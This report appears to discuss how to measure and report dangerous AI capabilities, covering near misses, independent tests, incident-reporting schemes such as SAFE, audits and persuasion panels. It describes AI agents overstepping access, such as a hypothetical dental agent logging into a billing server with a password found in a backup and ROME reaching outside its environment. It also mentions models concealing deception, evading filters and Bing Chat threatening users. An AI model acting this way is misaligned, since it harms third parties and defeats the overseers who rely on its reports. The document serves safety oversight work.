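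Better tests can reduce the number of trials needed. In one of Kaur's invented examples, skilled testers succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If they fail once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless responses on a benchmark where the dangerous model does harm once in 1,000 responses. This is a good reason to attack a model before its release. But measuring the two percentages for a real team would require models already known to be safe or dangerous.

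### What near misses add

Near misses can reveal a danger early, as in aviation, but on their own they don't lower the upper limit on the rate of harm. Suppose the dental agent tries 40 times in 2 million jobs to enter a hospital's network, and a filter blocks every attempt. With no successful entries, the upper limit is 3 in 2 million, or 1.5 per million jobs, the same as if the agent had never tried.

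The near misses give almost the same figure. The agent made 20 attempts per million jobs, and the filter blocked all 40 attempts, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%. Multiplying 20 by 7% gives an upper limit of about 1.4 entries per million jobs.

The near misses become more useful if the company tests the filter separately. If the filter blocks 3,000 similar commands in a row, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, and the estimated limit falls to about 0.02 entries per million jobs. Bishop, a software reliability researcher at City University London, makes the related argument that testing alone can't show a low enough failure rate for critical software such as avionics, but that engineers can justify stronger claims if they also consider outside protections and faults corrected during use.

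The lower estimate would be wrong if the agent found a way round the filter or hid its attempts. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, describes this kind of problem. Unlike a flat tyre on a moving car, which is an evident failure, a flat spare is a hidden one that the driver may discover only in an emergency. Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them when it has a reason to. If they then train it to pass the test, they may teach it to conceal the deception, so a fall in recorded near misses could mean that the danger had grown.

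### Lessons from other industries

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from fields such as transport and medicine: tests should predict performance in real use, researchers should keep revising what they measure, and testing needs permanent institutions. By December 2023, less than 6% of evaluations of generative AI covered how people interact with it. Testing institutions need funding. Running HELM, a large set of tests, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

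*Beyond Training (2026)* also warns that without the separation aviation has between airlines, regulators and investigators, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

Weidinger and colleagues also concede three differences between generative AI and older technologies. People can use it for almost anything, the same input can produce different outputs, and long relationships with an AI system may cause harms that develop over time. The range of uses is the biggest obstacle to calculating an accident rate. A flight has a clear beginning and end, but a chatbot may give tax advice, write code and discuss an election, and no single unit of exposure suits all three. Variable outputs are easier to handle, because testers can repeat a run. Long relationships matter especially for persuasion, since most of the evidence on it comes from single conversations.

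Testing can begin before any accident happens. Aircraft makers simulate a design before anyone flies in it, and drug companies test a drug in stages before giving it to many patients. Weidinger and colleagues want AI developers to test before release, monitor what happens afterwards and use the results to improve the tests.

The MIRI essay draws on industrial safety to reach a harsher conclusion, that people should not build superintelligence until they have the expertise to do it safely. Reliability engineers usually have years or decades of failure data and detailed models of how a plant works, while AI companies have benchmarks. Mature industries don't begin an operation unless they can guarantee the required level of safety. The essay includes an engineer's very rough estimate that the largest single risk a well-run oil or gas company routinely accepts is a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death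 per year. The essay treats human extinction as the worst credible result of advanced AI.

A refinery could not show from its own history that its risk of a fatal accident is as low as 1 in 10,000 per year, because that would take 30,000 years without a death. Engineers can instead estimate the risk from the failure rates of valves, pumps and other parts, which fail often enough to measure. AI developers have no comparable data on parts, which is a deeper problem than having no past catastrophes to study.

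The essay's figure for the likelihood of extinction is much weaker evidence because it measures opinion. It comes from a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. The essay's case for a ban also concerns a different danger from cyberattacks and persuasion. Those two may cause smaller harms that provide warnings before a disaster. But the essay's request that companies publish their residual risk (the risk left after their precautions) also applies to cyberattacks, though with today's risk models an honest answer would be a very wide range.

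### Waiting for proof

A clean incident record can encourage governments to do nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the 1986 disaster. Nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

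Casper and colleagues were responding to calls for AI policy to be based on evidence. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep their existing approach until they understood AI's marginal risk. Their caution is reasonable, because a strict rule based on a mistaken forecast can also do damage.

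Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to document risks or report incidents. Weak evidence may justify delaying substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence. Without process rules, companies can choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.

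The two sides are closer than this suggests. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting, but according to Casper and colleagues it didn't specify what regulators should do about it. The two groups still disagree, largely about whether the law should compel companies to provide evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that process rules usually impose much lighter burdens than substantive ones. This is convincing for a requirement to register models, but less so for a reporting duty so broad that officials can't find the serious cases among the reports.

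A government that waited for incident records to prove that AI persuasion is dangerous would never act. Without that proof, it could still require developers to study the risk. Restricting what chatbots may say about politics would be a substantive rule, and the evidence that chatbots' persuasive effects fade is a fair reason to be cautious about imposing it.

By the time there is enough data on cyberattacks to show that a model is dangerous, it may be too late to act. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's safety best after its widespread use, when it has become harder to change. Open-weight models are an extreme case because their developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

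## What a measurement system for dangerous AI capabilities would need

A useful measurement system would connect a model's pre-release test results with records of how much people use it and what goes wrong after release. By late 2026, some parts of such a system existed, mostly as pilots, drafts and voluntary promises, and they covered cyberattacks far better than persuasion.

### Test sets that developers can't see

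An organisation that doesn't build models would keep a set of secret tasks, run the tests and publish the scores.

AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that NIST launched in July 2026, is an early version of such a system. Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can get, with a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models for testing (NIST, 2026). NIST then publishes each model's score with a measure of uncertainty. It hopes to offer hundreds of tasks eventually, but it started with three tests and results from one model, and its road map has no dates.

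The three tests in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* all involve analysing images. A cyber range would be hard to add, because it is a working network that responds to what the model does, while AITE is built around datasets. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can stay away.

Testers and developers both have something to protect. If testers send their tasks to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could keep a copy. If the developer hands over the model, the testers have to guard a file that thieves and foreign governments would want. In March 2026 the US testing centre agreed to work on this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for sharing data securely. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research into tests in which the data, the model or the benchmark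 stays confidential. Its example is measuring workers' productivity, so a confidential cyber test may be some way off.

Anyone who stole a private cyber test built from unpatched flaws could use it to attack real systems. The testers would therefore have to report the flaws to the software's makers quickly, and would then need new ones. Publishing the old tasks at that point would let outsiders check them for mistakes.

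### The same test, run the same way

To compare models, testers need to keep the test conditions the same for each one. They should also rerun an older model each time, because a change in its score means that something about the test has changed.

Two institutes could also test the same model separately, which would show how much the result depends on who runs the test. Fifty runs of GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range would cost each institute about $21,000 in computing, a small sum for a test that may influence the release of a major product.

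A fixed computing budget tends to understate what newer models can do, so testers would need two results for each model. One would come from a test under the old conditions, for comparison with earlier models, and the other from the testers' best attempt to elicit the model's capabilities.

The British and American institutes are the obvious candidates to run these tests, having already tested Kimi K3 together, but they may not have enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that would require the US centre to evaluate frontier models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on the centre's capacity. The framework also assumes a new market of private assessors, but the Institute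 for Security and Technology suggests that a government body could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

### How much people use AI systems

Exposure data would include the number of conversations or agent jobs, what they were for and what the system had permission to do. Developers hold most of this information, and much of it is private.

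In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool for analysing conversations while protecting users' privacy. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar ones. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. They could use a method like this to estimate how many people ask a chatbot about an election without anyone reading their messages. But each developer can choose its own categories and what to publish, so outsiders can't simply add up results from different developers.

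For agents, the hardest choice is the unit for measuring incident rates, such as commands or requests. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that, according to the security company BeyondTrust, coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests. At that ratio, one incident per million commands would be about one per 100,000 requests.

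What counts as an incident matters just as much. Lebanon24 also mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about 4 per 100,000. This is probably Anthropic's review, which found three breached organisations, so counting organisations instead of incidents would halve the rate.

As with Anthropic's test runs, a count of jobs by level of access would be more useful than a total. Developers and cloud companies could report the number of jobs in which an agent had internet access or could use stored passwords. They may resist, since competitors could learn from the figures how well their products are selling. The count would not include jobs run privately on open-weight models.

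### Logs of what agents did

An agent's log should let someone else reconstruct an event. It would include the instructions, each command and its result, the passwords or accounts the agent used, and the exact model version. It would also record blocked commands, to preserve evidence of near misses. The company running the agent would normally keep the log, in a place the agent can't alter.

Public accounts of incidents rarely contain this much detail. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, compiled by the AI company Manifold Security. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the root cause. The median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. The list leaves out incidents that companies never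 disclosed, so it can't show how long the typical incident stays hidden.

Good logs also help a company recognise when its own agent has caused an incident. A reader's comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* gives the example of ROME, an agent that Alibaba was training. A firewall caught it reaching outside its environment, and the team first assumed it was an ordinary security incident. They traced the activity to the agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records.

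Detailed logs are risky to keep. A log of the hypothetical dental agent's work would contain patients' files and the practices' passwords, so someone who stole it might not need to break into the practices. Companies could encrypt the logs, remove passwords and limit who can read them, but deleting too much would make an investigation impossible.

### SAFE, the industry's proposal for confidential reports

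In July 2026, days after the Hugging Face breach became public, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that share tools for AI safety and cyber defence. A week after forming, the alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for repeated failures and recommend ways to prevent them. It might also publish reusable tests, which would connect incident reports with evaluations.

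Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* and Cybersecurity Dive give the proposed deadlines:

- Tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if their data may credibly have been exposed.
- Send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- Publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate.
- Report on repairs within 90 days.

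Members would have to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, permissions and credentials. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a member would have to report a break-in even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

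Under the federal practices, someone has to establish whether an attacker directed the agent before classifying an event. If the agent breached confidential information, SAFE would probably require a report either way.

Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE was modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system. He compared the harness, the software through which an agent uses its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. But NASA's system collects people's accounts, not recordings. SAFE would combine confidential reporting with recorded evidence and published findings, and these can conflict. For example, a company may hesitate to hand over a complete log if it must publish an account of the same event within 30 days.

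SAFE also doesn't offer formal legal protection. The alliance expects companies to participate because security teams already share information about threats, and Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". This is weak evidence that companies will report their own failures, because sharing a criminal's methods carries much less legal risk than admitting that your own agent broke into a customer's network.

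SAFE still seems to be a draft. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) called it a proposal on 3 September, and Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as a current request for comments. Nobody appears to have announced its adoption since.

Even if the alliance adopts SAFE, the most important companies may not take part. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance, saying hundreds and hundreds of companies* (2026) reported in October that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members. Those four made the disclosures that followed the Hugging Face breach, and none would have had to report to SAFE. Hugging Face, a member, could have reported the breach, but it didn't have OpenAI's logs.

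### A pilot's objection

Gabriel Accascina, who wrote the CircleID article, is a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence. He once flew into the corner of a restricted area near a busy airport because another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and he thought he had clearance to enter. He reported the mistake to NASA because it couldn't punish him and had no commercial interest.

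Accascina thinks SAFE lacks an equivalent holder for its reports. The participating organisations would run it, and governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers". The draft does recommend that no single company or part of the industry control the findings. This would stop Nvidia from suppressing a report about its own products, but it wouldn't help if the members shared an interest in hiding a common weakness.

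He proposes giving public-interest bodies, such as the OECD, a part in defining incidents and distributing the lessons, but he doesn't want governments to run SAFE or see its confidential reports. Lessons would be public by default, with narrow exceptions that someone else could review. The company whose system failed could point out errors and risks, but couldn't decide alone whether to publish. He wants this settled before the pilot begins, because the categories and working relationships will be hard to change later.

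The reader who described ROME raised the harder problem that lawmakers may be unwilling to give AI companies the kind of immunity that pilots get. Air traffic controllers can also see an aircraft on radar even if its pilot reports nothing, while an AI oversight body that relies on voluntary reports sees only what companies give it. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record. That would be an improvement, but even a record held by a trusted organization would omit incidents that nobody reports.

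### Three proposals that give government a larger role

*Message Incoming*, a memo by Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes sending the reports to a hub at NIST, a public agency that doesn't regulate AI companies. Anyone could submit a report and hide their identity from everyone except the hub's staff. Contributors who let others see an edited version of their report would get fuller access to the data. The memo also calls for whistleblower protection. It estimates the cost at $10–25 million a year, which Congress would probably have to provide.

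GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, would change the existing reporting laws. It has seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include events during training, testing and a developer's internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it.
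5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out legal protection for early, candid reports.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation addresses the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal evaluation. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also used the breach to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements. The third recommendation addresses the limits that OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood. An investigator with legal powers could examine the company's safeguards too. These powers would also expose trade secrets and security weaknesses to more people, so the investigator would need good security.

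*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) makes the strictest proposal. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model can't help a technical user with no security expertise find and exploit flaws in realistic conditions. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovery. The agency could examine the model and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

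| Proposal | Who would report | Who would receive reports | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Members, by agreement | An exchange run by its members | Shared recommendations |
| Croxton and colleagues | Anyone, voluntarily | NIST | Follow-up by staff and warnings to other agencies |
| GovAI | Frontier developers, by law | Authorities under state and EU laws | Independent investigation and monitored repairs |
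| Ortega | Frontier developers, by law | A national government agency | Investigation and compulsory changes |

All four proposals include near misses. They differ mainly in how they would get companies to report embarrassing events honestly. SAFE relies on goodwill, the FAS hub on confidentiality and Ortega on mandatory reporting, while GovAI would combine mandatory reporting with some legal protection. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests another incentive, in which developers pay a sum in advance and get it back gradually as they report in good faith.

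GovAI's combination seems the most promising for serious incidents, since companies disclosed little in 2026 when disclosure was voluntary. It would still miss events that developers don't notice. Ortega's proposal mainly covers models after their public release, although Ortega accepts that developers could write such a case for internal use too. Without that extension, the proposal might not have covered the Hugging Face breach.

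A single report also has to reach everyone who can act on it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a system that would send one report to all the developers and authorities who need it. It was still a demonstration in July, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. The large developers have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, but Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how members use it unclear, so it may not meet this need.

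### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor checks whether a company's safety controls work as the company claims. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine models during training, when outsiders may not know the models exist. Both could find unreported incidents, but they can calculate an incident rate only if they also record how many runs or jobs they examined.

Illinois went beyond California's law by providing for independent audits of large developers in SB 315. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators and OpenAI promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes outside audits. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary, names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they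 must test. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking among the risks to monitor, but not persuasion.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body. It would be modeled on the self-regulatory organization that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The planners hadn't decided whether it should test models itself. Some people in the industry fear it could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models.

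If this body and SAFE both go ahead, the industry could have two sets of incident definitions. The companies with the most powerful models would also choose who is qualified to audit them. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for an independent clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and help assign them to audits, which would make it harder for a developer to pick a lenient auditor.

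### A standing panel for persuasion

Incident reports can't capture persuasion, so measuring it requires regular experiments. A large, representative standing panel of volunteers would take part several times a year. Some would talk to the newest model, some to an older one and some to a chatbot that avoids politics. Each study would otherwise follow the standard persuasion experiment.

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about:

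n = 15.7 × (spread of the ratings / difference to detect)²

If the standard deviation of ratings is 25 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a 2-point difference between two models takes about 2,450 people per group. If the researchers use each person's first rating to predict the second, and the correlation between them is 0.8, the remaining standard deviation is 15 points and about 880 people per group are enough. At £12 an hour for half an hour, paying participants in three groups of that size would cost about £16,000. Recruiting a representative panel and keeping people in it for years would cost far more.

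Universities already run panels like this for other research. The Dutch LISS panel, for example, has surveyed several thousand households since 2007 and lends equipment to those without internet access. A university could run an AI panel with public funding, and developers would only have to supply their models. Members could also volunteer their chatbot histories, which would show how often people discuss politics with AI when no researcher has asked them to.

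Panel members might become warier after several experiments, so the researchers would need to replace some of them regularly and compare the newcomers with those who stayed. The researchers would also have to tell members afterwards which claims were false, and avoid experiments that could affect a real election. Publishing the most persuasive prompts would help dishonest campaigns, so the researchers might publish average effects but share the full prompts only with other researchers.

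### Checking old scores against later incidents

Testers could turn a score into a forecast that can be checked against later events. For example, they might estimate that if a developer releases a new model with certain safeguards, there is a 20% chance that someone will document it completing an unassisted break-in at a real company within a year. The forecast needs to name the safeguards because they may prevent the break-in.

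A simple way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Five forecasts for each of 20 models would give 100 forecasts a year, though forecasts about the same model would often be right or wrong together.

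A statistics office or university could check the forecasts with a small staff. The organisation that made the forecasts shouldn't do this, because it would have a reason to interpret doubtful cases in its own favour. As with EPSS, the greatest weakness would be undetected harm.

Ortega's definition of an incident would produce a similar check automatically. If a developer has claimed that a model can't help amateurs exploit software flaws, and an amateur then exploits one with its help, that would count against the claim. But developers would have a reason to word their claims so vaguely that no event could contradict them, so the agency would need to review the wording before release.

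### One event, from log to revised test

Suppose the dental agent is updating a practice's computers. It finds an old password in a backup file and uses it to log in to the billing company's server. All the details and figures here are invented.

The agent's log records the instructions, the command and the password's source. An automatic monitor detects that the server isn't on the job's list. The company stops the agent, cancels the password and saves the log. It tells the billing company the same day, while that company still has its own records. By Friday it has sent a confidential report to the neutral holder.

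The organization that holds the incident reports has two similar ones from other companies whose agents used passwords they found in backups, which brings the total to three. According to developers' exposure data, agents could read old backups in 400,000 jobs that year. The rate is therefore 7.5 incidents per million jobs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 22. Dividing by all 22 million jobs would have given about 0.14 per million, which understates the risk in jobs where agents can read old backups.

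Independent investigators build a copy of the network and run the same agent 200 times with a password planted in a backup. The agent uses the password in 30 runs. When they add an instruction never to use passwords found in files, the number falls to 4. The instruction helps, but they also recommend blocking the agent's access to old backups. The holder warns other companies without naming the one that reported the incident.

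Before release, the testers gave a 10% chance that the agent would enter an outside company's system in its first year. Their forecast now scores 0.81, which could be bad luck. But when they review their test networks, they find that none contained an old password. They add several private tasks that do, and run the original agent on them for a baseline. They run the same test on the next version before its release and publish its score with a new forecast.
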